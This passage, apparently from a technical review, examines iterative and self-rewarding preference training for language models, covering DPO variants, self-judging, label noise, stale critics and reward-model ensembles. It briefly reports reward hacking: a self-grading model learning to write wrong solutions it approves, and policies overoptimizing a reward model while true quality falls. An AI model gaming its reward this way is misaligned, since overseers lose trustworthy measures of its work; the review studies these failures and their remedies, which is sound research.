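Training on the policy's uncorrected rankings alone added only 0.6 points. The length penalty added another 5.6. With the penalty in place, mixing in the original pairs made almost no difference in that round. The developers supplied the penalty, so most of the gain did not come from the policy's judgement alone.

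Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024), in *SeRA*, use the implicit reward to filter the original labels as well as to create new ones. After one pass of ordinary DPO, the policy measures the gap between the two implicit rewards in every original pair, and the method keeps the 70% of pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the labelled winner. The policy also writes four responses to each prompt, and its highest-rated and lowest-rated responses form new pairs. To reduce the influence of any one version's biases, the third round averages two implicit rewards:

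r = 0.7 log( π₂ / π₁ ) + 0.3 log( π₁ / π₀ )

π₀ is the starting model, and π₁ and π₂ are the policies after the first two rounds. Computing the average requires keeping three versions of the policy, which uses some of the memory saved by having no critic.

Ko and colleagues had Claude 3 compare each final policy's answers to AlpacaEval prompts with those of its starting model. The figures are win rates in percent.

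| Method | TinyLlama 1.1B | Pythia 2.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1 | 53.0 | 71.4 |
| DPO with an updated reference model | 64.5 | 63.2 | 89.0 |
| SeRA, same number of pairs | 74.2 | 70.7 | 86.9 |
| SeRA, more self-labelled pairs | 70.0 | 77.4 | 92.7 |

With the number of pairs held equal, SeRA improved the two smaller models by 7 to 10 points but did not improve Mistral. For the last row, self-labelled pairs were added until they numbered twice the original dataset, so those policies also trained on more data. Increasing this to three times the original number made results slightly worse.

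The filter helped most when many labels were wrong. After Ko and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random, TinyLlama's win rate was 48.6% with DPO and 66.1% with SeRA. They attribute this to networks' tendency to learn patterns shared by many examples before memorizing individual ones. A policy that has learned the general pattern will often contradict a reversed label, and the filter then drops that pair.

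*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the log-ratio to write responses instead of ranking them. At each step, it favours tokens that became more likely during preference training, provided they are still reasonably probable under the policy. These responses become the preferred ones in new pairs, and ordinary samples become the rejected ones. The average gain over the starting models, including runs that trained a larger model on a small model's responses, was about 16.5%. Ordinary DPO had already raised the average benchmark score of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 22.8 to 37.8, so the log-ratio method may account for only a small part of such gains.

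### Comparisons with a separate reward model

Chen and colleagues tested whether a reward model would have labelled Zephyr's responses better than the implicit reward did. They trained one from the same starting model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, then had GPT-4o judge 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs and their reward model on 62.4%. An outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

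This is the opposite of what most of the experiments on unfamiliar data found, and the choice of pairs may explain it. The 500 pairs came from the dataset that DICE built by using the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of 16 responses. Any critic looks more accurate on pairs selected because its own scores for the two responses were far apart. Pairs drawn at random would have given a fairer test.

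Ko and colleagues compared the final policies from training TinyLlama with SeRA and with online labels from a Mistral-7B reward model. SeRA's win rates were 66.1% on HH-RLHF and 62.7% on Reddit summaries, compared with 64.6% and 59.5% using the reward model's labels. With only its filter and no self-labelled pairs, SeRA reached 65.4% and 61.0%. The self-generated labels added 0.7 and 1.7 points, so the result is mostly evidence for filtering the original data.

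Experiments that changed only the critic give less support to self-labelling. In Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO, labels from a reward model helped almost four times as much as labels from the implicit reward, and in D2PO, self-labelling failed to converge on two of four tasks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds indirect evidence from online DPO with separate judges. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, results kept improving as judges that gave only a verdict grew larger than the policy, a gain that a policy judging itself can't get.

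### Prompting the policy to grade itself

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B to both answer prompts and grade answers. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To build the grading examples, they had the model write a justification and a score for responses that humans had already ranked, and kept those whose scores matched the human order. Each later round followed the same cycle as DICE, with new prompts from a fixed chat model and four responses to each prompt. The policy graded each response three times, giving up to five points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the researchers averaged the grades. They dropped the pair if the best and worst responses had equal grades.

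The two rounds used 3,964 and 6,942 pairs. The judge's accuracy in the table is its agreement with human rankings on held-out pairs.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Judge's accuracy (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | – | 65.1 | – |
| Fine-tuned on answers and grading | 9.94 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After the first round of DPO | 15.38 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
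| After the second round | 20.44 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but it isn't corrected for length, and the answers also became twice as long. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions.

The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Training it on grading examples based on human rankings raised its accuracy by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added 3 more. The test set had only 541 examples, so chance could account for much of the 3-point gain. The results also don't separate the benefit of a better judge from the benefit of labelling fresh samples, which a frozen judge could do too.

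The policy improved little, if at all, in mathematics and reasoning. Its MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

Prompted grading also needs a capable model. Ko and colleagues found that TinyLlama returned meaningless text when asked for a grade, and that Mistral 7B once gave a score of 10 on a 5-point scale. With Mistral, the pairs chosen by the implicit reward overlapped 74% with Claude 3's, against 62% for prompted grading, and choosing them took 4.3 hours instead of 54.6. The wording of the prompt matters too. When Yuan and colleagues described the five grades as quality levels instead of points to add up, the accuracy of the model fine-tuned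 only on answers dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%.

Later work tries to fix weaknesses in this approach. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also compares its own written judgements and trains on the better ones. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the poor results in mathematics by having the model judge individual solution steps. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the rejected response from an earlier version of the policy and the preferred one from a temporary, further-trained version, which keeps the two responses different enough for the policy to learn from them.

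### Why self-training strengthens what the policy already favours

Consider DICE without its length penalty or original pairs. If training is exact and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the implicit reward, the next policy is

π_next(y | x) ∝ π_now(y | x) × π_now(y | x) / π_before(y | x)

Each round repeats the previous change, so the changes multiply, as they do with a fixed critic and a reference model that moves every round. After T rounds, the policy matches what the original DPO training would have produced with β divided by T + 1. Developers could have reached it without new samples by weakening the penalty for leaving the reference model. Real training is less exact, but this helps explain why the uncorrected rankings added so little.

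*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler self-reward, the log-probability of the response itself. With β = 1 and the current policy as reference, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which never changes the order of the answers. A policy that gives four answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% moves to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% after one round, and to 72%, 23%, 5% and less than 1% after two. Over those two rounds, accuracy rises from 40% to 72% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 23% if the second is correct.

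*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this process *sharpening* and argues that it can bring out hidden knowledge. A model may rate good responses highly and still have trouble generating them. For example, a policy might start an answer with "The" 60% of the time and then split evenly between two wrong answers. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "It" and always continues to the right answer. The right answer is the likeliest complete response, at 40% against 30% for each wrong one, but picking the likeliest token at each step starts with "The" and produces a wrong answer. Squaring and renormalizing the response probabilities twice raises the right answer to 61%, so picking the likeliest token at each step then produces it.

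Sharpening can't help when the answer the policy rates highest is wrong. A policy that has learned a false date will write it often and rate it highly, so each round of sharpening makes the mistake more frequent. A separate critic trained on the same data can share the error, but it might make different ones instead.

### Theory and tests of when it stops working

Fu and colleagues ask how many samples a policy needs before it concentrates on its own likeliest response. Their measure of the starting model, κ₀, is the average of one over the probability of that response, so a model that gives its favourite a 2% chance on every prompt has κ₀ = 50. In the worst case, after one round with n samples, the share of prompts on which the policy still gives its favourite at most a 50% chance is at least on the order of √(κ₀/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. After T rounds,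 their upper limit on such failures is proportional to

( 1/√n ) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

where c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to its favourite on any prompt in any round. The second term shrinks exponentially with more rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-training overcomes a poor start. By their definition, however, c includes the starting model, so 1/c is never smaller than κ₀. The first term is therefore at least as large as the second from the beginning, and extra rounds can at most halve the limit. The guarantee also concerns only confidence. A policy that becomes certain of wrong answers satisfies it perfectly.

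He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested the danger on reasoning problems, using a model's confidence or the majority vote among its answers as the reward. With every method, accuracy rose and then fell. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. Training on small, specialized datasets avoided the collapse. The paper does not analyze prompted grading.

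Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested prompted grading by controlling how often the judge was right. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts, treating GPT-5's verdicts as correct, and lowered the model's accuracy as a judge by reversing some of its correct verdicts. They then repeated the training with a frozen judge. The table shows the change in answer quality after three rounds, from a starting score of 89.9%.

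| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Policy judges itself | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 84.8% (no labels changed) | +2.3 | – |
| 80.6% | +0.3 | – |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −0.6 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −35.5 |

At 72.1% agreement, the frozen judge did almost no harm, while the policy that judged itself lost 13 points. The bad labels damaged the self-judging policy's judgments as well as its answers, since both depend on the same weights. The judge can therefore get worse as the policy does, as well as improve with it as Yuan and colleagues hoped.

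The break-even point of around 80% doesn't carry over to other settings. It was different for a smaller Llama model, and DICE improved its policies even though its rankings agreed with GPT-4o only 70% of the time. Agreement is also an incomplete measure of a judge. Since about 90% of the starting answers were good, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the actual judge did, without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

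CREAM, a proposed safeguard, gives labels more weight when successive versions of the policy rank the responses the same way. This reduces the influence of unstable judgements, but not of mistakes that every version makes.

A few correct answers from outside may help more. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that graded its own solutions eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed. Giving the judge the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this. *SPARK* (2025) goes further and trains a single model to solve problems and to judge solutions, using automatic correctness checks for both.

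A judge can improve as it adapts alongside the policy. In *J-Zero* (2026), such a judge's accuracy on *RM-Bench* rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain came on pairs where the better response had the plainer style. For a strong policy, these are the pairs where the judge's accuracy matters most.

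## How do poor early samples degrade the training data of later rounds, and what prevents it?

Poor early samples can leave later rounds with little to learn from, and labelling errors from early rounds can spread into later samples. The evidence is mostly indirect, because most experiments cover a single round or change the critic instead of the samples. The best-supported precautions are to improve the preferred responses and to keep adding gold labels on the policy's latest output.

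Damage can reach later rounds in four ways:

- Both responses in a pair are poor, so the label rewards the less bad one.
- Pairs from early rounds stay in the training data after the policy has outgrown them.
- The critic learned from early samples and misjudges later ones.
- Wrong labels change the policy, and its next samples repeat the error.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO from the same initial data. Iterative DPO did better, although its preference model started from the same checkpoint as both policies. In that experiment, the benefit of further rounds outweighed any harm from early samples.

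### When both responses are poor

Suppose a policy writes two answers that deserve 2 and 3 out of 10. The label correctly marks the 3 as better, and DPO makes that answer more likely, but the pair contains no example of an answer that deserves an 8.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO learns from such data. If preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

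π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Training therefore shifts probability towards whatever is more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. They also state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. This can't be literally true, because probabilities must sum to one. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response, the missing response's score stays the same, but its probability can fall as others rise.

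The table shows this for a policy that can give three answers. Training raises the score of the middling answer by 1 and lowers the score of the worst by 1.

| Quality of the answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 10 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 out of 10 | 49% | 87% |
| 8 out of 10 | 1% | 0.7% |

Average quality rises from 2.6 to 2.9, but the chance that eight new samples include the good answer falls from 7.7% to 5.1%, so the next round is slightly less likely to have that answer to train on. A real network shares weights between responses, so training on the middling answer could make the good one more likely if the two are similar.

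Pan and colleagues tested how much the quality of each response matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts and sorted the available responses by quality with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the average reward of the preferred responses, the average gap to the rejected ones, and the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before DPO.

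| Reward of preferred response | Gap to rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate rises with the quality of the preferred response in every row. Improving the preferred responses while keeping a similar quality gap between them and the rejected ones added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the preferred responses unchanged added only 0.8 to 1.4.

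Even the worst of these datasets improved the policy by almost 9 points, so poor pairs reduced the benefit of training but didn't make the policy worse. But the responses came from a range of other models, and some may have been better than anything the policy could write, an advantage missing from pairs that a weak policy samples from itself.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, reached a similar conclusion with the same starting model and a different judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that rated responses from 0 to 9. Training with DPO on pairs whose preferred response was rated at least 8 gave an average result across several benchmarks 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose preferred response was rated 6 or less. The two datasets had the same distribution of score gaps.

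These results suggest filtering pairs by absolute quality as well as by score gap. The gain over ordinary data is much smaller than 9 points, because ordinary data already contains many good pairs. When He and colleagues added the filter to a recipe that already selected moderate score gaps, the average rose from 42.6 to 44.0. The filter needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. It also removes prompts with no good response, which may be the ones where the policy most needs to improve.

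Developers can keep such prompts by drawing more samples for them. If the policy gives a good answer 1% of the time, 69 samples have an even chance of including at least one. When that takes too much compute, a stronger model or a person can supply the preferred response.

In *AIR*, mixing the policy's responses with those of other models worked better than using either source alone. But when every preferred response came from another model and every rejected one from the policy, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9, slightly below the untrained policy's 16.9. *AIR* suggests that the policy learned to recognize the source of a response instead of its quality.

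Pan and colleagues tried nearly the same combination and had no such failure. They kept the best available responses as the preferred ones and drew the rejected ones from the policy as it changed. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 reached 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from fine-tuning on the preferred responses. One possible reason for the difference is that the rejected responses in *AIR* came from the starting policy, so training kept pushing the policy away from text it no longer produced.

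Fresh samples also help less when the preferred responses are poor. Replacing a tenth of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the policy added 4.9 points when the preferred responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that varied candidates matter too, because a limited number of samples from one policy covers only a small part of the possible responses.

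More rounds can partly repair poor coverage. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that updating both the reference model and the sampling policy moves later rounds towards responses with higher reward. This works only if early rounds move the policy in a useful direction, and in the three-answer example they moved it away from the best answer.

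Some starting policies may be too weak for one round to do much. If a model never gives its most likely next token more than a 90% chance, its most likely 100-token response has a probability of at most about 1 in 38,000. Fu and colleagues derive a worst-case limit for self-rewarding policies, which implies that one round with about 38,000 samples can't reliably concentrate the policy on that response. The limit concerns only the policy's confidence, not its fit to human preferences.

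### When old pairs stay in the data

If every round adds the same number of pairs and developers keep them all, pairs from earlier rounds make up half the data in round two, three quarters in round four and 90% in round ten. Most of the training is then on mistakes the policy may no longer make.

The DPO loss partly corrects for this by giving less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled. If the policy's implicit reward favours the labelled winner by 3, the pair has a weight of 0.05. But if the label is wrong and, after further training, the implicit reward favours the other response by 3, the weight is 0.95. A wrong old label can therefore have about twenty times the weight of a right one.

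This correction depends on which model is the reference. If every round keeps the original reference model, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe, the implicit rewards carry over from round to round. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, all implicit rewards reset to zero and every old pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Keeping old pairs is then riskier, because the policy trains on each one as if it were new.

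The clearest comparison of keeping and dropping old data concerns the critic's training data, not the policy's DPO pairs. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, critics trained on all the labels so far did best. But by the fourth round, they had four times as many labels as critics trained on only the latest labels or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds.

The two smaller sets were equal in size, so comparing them is a fairer test of how the age of the labels affects the critic. The critic trained on the sample, about three quarters of which came from earlier rounds, did slightly better than the one trained on the latest labels alone. So older pairs did not visibly harm the critic, even when they replaced newer ones.

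Two features of the experiment make old data look useful. All the labels came from the gold source, so old labels were as accurate as new ones. The policy also restarted each round from the same fine-tuned model, so its first responses resembled those in the oldest data. Old pairs could be less useful with silver labels and a policy that continues from the previous round.

Research on generative models that train on their own output also gives a reason to keep old data, because a model's output degrades when each generation learns only from the last. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes two ways to keep such training stable: adding real data in every round, and storing earlier samples for reuse alongside new real data. Old samples protect against degradation by preserving variety, whether or not they are good examples of a preferred response.

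Developers can drop pairs whose preferred response is worse than what the policy now writes, instead of dropping pairs by age. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, use a reward model to make this comparison. For example, if it scores an old preferred response 3 and the policy's new response to the same prompt 5, they remove the pair. They found that poor text hurts DPO more than it hurts RLHF with a reward model, and that the filter improved the final policy.

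The filter requires extra sampling and scoring during training. It also depends on a critic that can score the newest responses accurately. If the critic overrates a habit the policy has just learned, the filter will treat good older pairs as inferior and remove them, even though they might have corrected the habit.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the responses and relabel them with the latest critic. For three rounds of 20,000 pairs, this requires 120,000 scores and no new text. If the new critic is right 75% of the time and the old one was right 65% of the time, each pair becomes equivalent to almost three times as many clean labels, by the earlier formula for noisy labels. Relabelling can correct wrong labels, but it doesn't improve the responses, so a pair with quality scores of 2 and 3 still doesn't show the policy what a response that scores 8 looks like.

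### When the critic is out of date

Even if the early samples weren't poor, a critic can also misjudge later samples because they look nothing like its training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, during training against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score almost always keeps rising, while quality by the gold standard rises for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

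Wolf and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO over repeated rounds and measured its gold score. In the first round, the score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting model, and it was negative beyond that point. At 200 nats, the policy gave its own responses on average exp(200) times the probability that the starting model did. By the fourth round, policies at the same distance still had positive scores.

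Fresh responses account for at least part of that improvement. A critic trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also prevented the collapse, though it had no more labels than the first-round critic. This is good evidence that a stale critic does harm and that new gold labels help. The experiment didn't vary the quality of early samples, so it isn't evidence about the effect of poor ones.

New labels didn't completely remove the problem. Once the policy had moved far from its start, the critic's scores differed from the gold scores more in overall distribution than in average. So a critic can look accurate on average and still be wrong about the unusual, very high-scoring responses that training favours.

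Combining several critics is an alternative to training one critic on all the data. Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of the critics from every round, averaged their weights, or used the lowest of their scores. With critics of 70 million parameters, the averages did about as well as the latest critic alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to training on all the data. Combining scores requires running every critic on every response. Training on all the data slows only the critic's training, since over four rounds the critics train on 10,000 prompts' worth of labels instead of 4,000.

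#### Damage that stays in the policy

If an early round damages the policy, better data and a better critic in later rounds may not repair it. Wolf and colleagues tested three starting points for each round: the original fine-tuned model, the latest policy, and a blend of the latest policy's weights with the weights it had at the start of the previous round.

Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that sampled old labels the same way but restarted each round improved every time. The blend improved steadily on average but couldn't correct the runs that had gone most wrong.

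Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a bad early round harms later ones. The harm passes through the policy's weights as well as its samples. Long training had reduced the variety of the policy's outputs, and Wolf and colleagues say this is why it couldn't recover.

Restarting the policy removes the damage but also discards everything the policy had learned, so each round must repeat the earlier optimization. It also limits how much the policy can improve in one round. A developer could restart only when quality on gold labels drops, which would keep the progress of good rounds but require setting aside some labels for checking.

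#### Improving the critic without new labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to keep the critic up to date without any further gold labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model. This *value head* reads only the prompt x and predicts V(x), the average score of the policy's responses to it. Each training step has five parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
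2. SAVE subtracts V(x) from each score and discards responses that are close to the predicted average.
3. The reward model trains to score the remaining above-average responses above V(x) and the below-average ones below it.
4. The value head trains towards the actual average score of the group.
5. The updated reward model scores the same responses again, and the policy trains on them with reinforcement learning.

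The filter in the second part keeps a response if σ(|r(x, y) − V(x)|) reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, r(x, y) must be at least 0.41 above or below the average, V(x). The threshold falls to 0.5 during training, and every response then passes, so the filter protects the critic only early on.

Wang and colleagues started from a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its accuracy on six public benchmarks. The table gives the average when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supplied the responses.

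| Reward model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At the start | 76.0 |
| After more training on UltraFeedback pairs | 76.4 |
| After training on its own best and worst responses | 76.1 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |

SAVE gained 1.3 points, and more than half of that gain depended on letting the policy change. Simply pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues explain that this pairing forces the reward model to separate two responses even if both are correct, so it learns superficial differences.

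The gain didn't extend to human preferences. On the Chatbot Arena votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, accuracy was 68.4% before SAVE and 68.6% after. With a weaker Qwen2.5 policy, accuracy fell to 67.5%, and the average gain was also smaller, at 0.7 points instead of 1.3. This fits the idea that poor samples make poor training data, but the two policies also came from different model generations.

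The improved reward model trained better policies. A new Qwen3 policy trained against it had a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% when trained against the original reward model. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 33.9% and 30.2%. The policy had scored 31.9% on Arena-Hard before this training, so training against the original reward model slightly lowered its score. Language models judged all these comparisons.

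SAVE needs several responses per prompt and an extra update of the reward model at every step. Its main weakness is that the reward model supplies its own training labels. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that maximizes reward also finds responses on which the reward model does badly, but finding these mistakes doesn't correct them. If the reward model overrates confident false answers, SAVE will count them as above average and train the reward model to keep scoring them highly. A person who labelled a few of those responses could correct the error, as the gold labels do in D2PO.

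### When wrong labels change the next samples

A wrong label does lasting damage if it changes what the policy writes, because the next round's pairs come from the changed policy. Theory on models that retrain on selected samples of their own output describes this process. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), earlier work showed that selecting samples with a fixed reward acts as a form of preference optimization. One such paper states the result optimistically in its title, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024).

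The same mathematics applies to a critic's mistakes. Suppose a policy gives short and long answers equally often and the two are equally good, but the critic scores long ones 0.5 higher. If selection favours each response in proportion to exp(score), every round multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The table compares this with training in which half the data in each round comes from people who write short and long answers equally often.

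| After round | Long answers, selected samples only | Long answers, half human data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 73% | 59% |
| 3 | 82% | 60% |
| 4 | 88% | 61% |

Without human data, the share of long answers approaches 100%, even though the critic's bias never grows. The change also becomes harder to undo, because fewer prompts have both long and short samples to compare. After round four, eight samples would contain no short answer for 36% of prompts, up from 0.4% at the start. Even a perfect critic couldn't create a pair that favours a short answer on those prompts.

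With half human data, the share of long answers settles at about 61%. But the human data would limit a real improvement in the same way. If long answers really were better by 0.5, the policy would still write them only about 61% of the time.

The results of DICE are consistent with this explanation, since replaying the original pairs helped much more when no penalty had corrected the policy's bias towards longer responses. Reusing existing human data requires only training time, while new human data costs as much as any other annotation. Neither helps with a bias that is also present in the human data.

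Selection can have other effects when several models learn from one another, as often happens with public preference datasets. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies this case. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* summarizes it as showing that even well-meant human selection may be amplified, weakened or reversed. A developer who replaces a critic may still inherit its preferences through responses from a model trained with the old critic.

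#### Does the error always grow?

Repeated training doesn't always strengthen a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a persona, such as a belief in its own luck or a dislike of people, then ran repeated cycles of DPO on its output. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, neither of these traits grew.

This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarts are the safest choice, though the two experiments measured different things. A restart prevents the multiplication shown in the table above because each round applies the critic's preference to the original policy instead of one that earlier rounds have already shifted. The new training pairs can still contain the old error, so a restart limits the spread of one round's mistake but doesn't remove it from the data.

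Errors should spread faster when the labeller changes along with the policy, because wrong labels can then also worsen the next round's labels. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) similarly argues that errors from noisy labels can accumulate when each round replaces the reference model.

#### Checking labels for confidence and consistency

One remedy is to train only on labels that the critic assigns with high confidence. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* applies this to the critic itself, using a reward model to label new pairs and then training it on those above a confidence threshold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% threshold requires the scores of the two responses in a pair to differ by at least 2.2.

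Discarding low-confidence pairs removes many mistakes on near-ties but leaves a smaller dataset. In the example with long answers, a bias of 0.5 gives two equally good responses a confidence of 62%, so the pair is dropped. But a bias of 2.5 gives a confidence of 92%, and the wrong label stays. The filter also favours pairs in which the longer response is also the better one, because their score gaps are widest. It can therefore make the labels more accurate while strengthening their association with length.

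Another remedy is to compare the judgements of different models. *TPMM-DPO* describes AIPO, which gives more weight to pairs where the reference model's preference matches the label and removes poor pairs where the two conflict. CREAM instead compares successive versions of the policy. Both methods need little more than extra scores from models that developers already have.

Neither check catches a mistake that all the compared models share, such as a preference for longer responses that began in the first round. Both checks also give less weight to pairs that the latest version judges correctly and the earlier one judges incorrectly, which could slow the correction of old mistakes.

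#### Training against several reward models

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) change how the policy learns from a label. Ordinary DPO treats the preferred response as the certain winner. If each response appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows without limit. Fisch and colleagues prove that β doesn't prevent this, and that the policies with the lowest loss include some that give almost no probability to the preferred responses.

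They instead train the policy to match the size of the gap between a reward model's scores:

L = ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) + β log( π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )²

If the reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4 and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy's log-ratios differ by 8. A larger difference raises the loss. A doubtful label with a small score gap therefore has a small effect, whereas DPO would keep pushing the log-ratios apart.

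This still copies any bias in the reward model, so Fisch and colleagues also train against several reward models. For each small batch, the policy learns from the reward model that best matches its current implicit rewards, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. In theory, this favours policies that do reasonably well even under the least favourable reward model.

The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts. An oracle reward model supplied the gold labels, and the 30,000 pairs were chosen so that the longer summary won in anywhere from 20% to 80% of them. Each of the five reward models in the set was trained on a subset of the pairs with a different bias towards or against length.

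When the longer summary was preferred in half the training comparisons or fewer, all the methods that matched reward-model scores beat DPO, and the set of five reward models generally did best. When it was preferred in more than 60%, a single reward model did best. The set helped most where the data favoured short summaries, because the oracle is biased towards long ones. In those runs, the policy often followed a reward model with the opposite bias to its training data.

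The gain on ordinary dialogue data was small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the policy trained against five reward models beat the DPO policy in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. The method requires training and running the extra reward models, but developers can compute all the scores once before training the policy.

The harder requirement is knowing the bias in advance. Fisch and colleagues built their five reward models around length because they had put the length bias into the data. When they instead used five checkpoints from the training of one reward model, they saw no benefit. They also trained for only one offline round, so their results show that the method resists a bias in the labels, but not whether it still does once the policy's own samples carry the bias. Running the method for several rounds on fresh samples and tracking their average length would test this.
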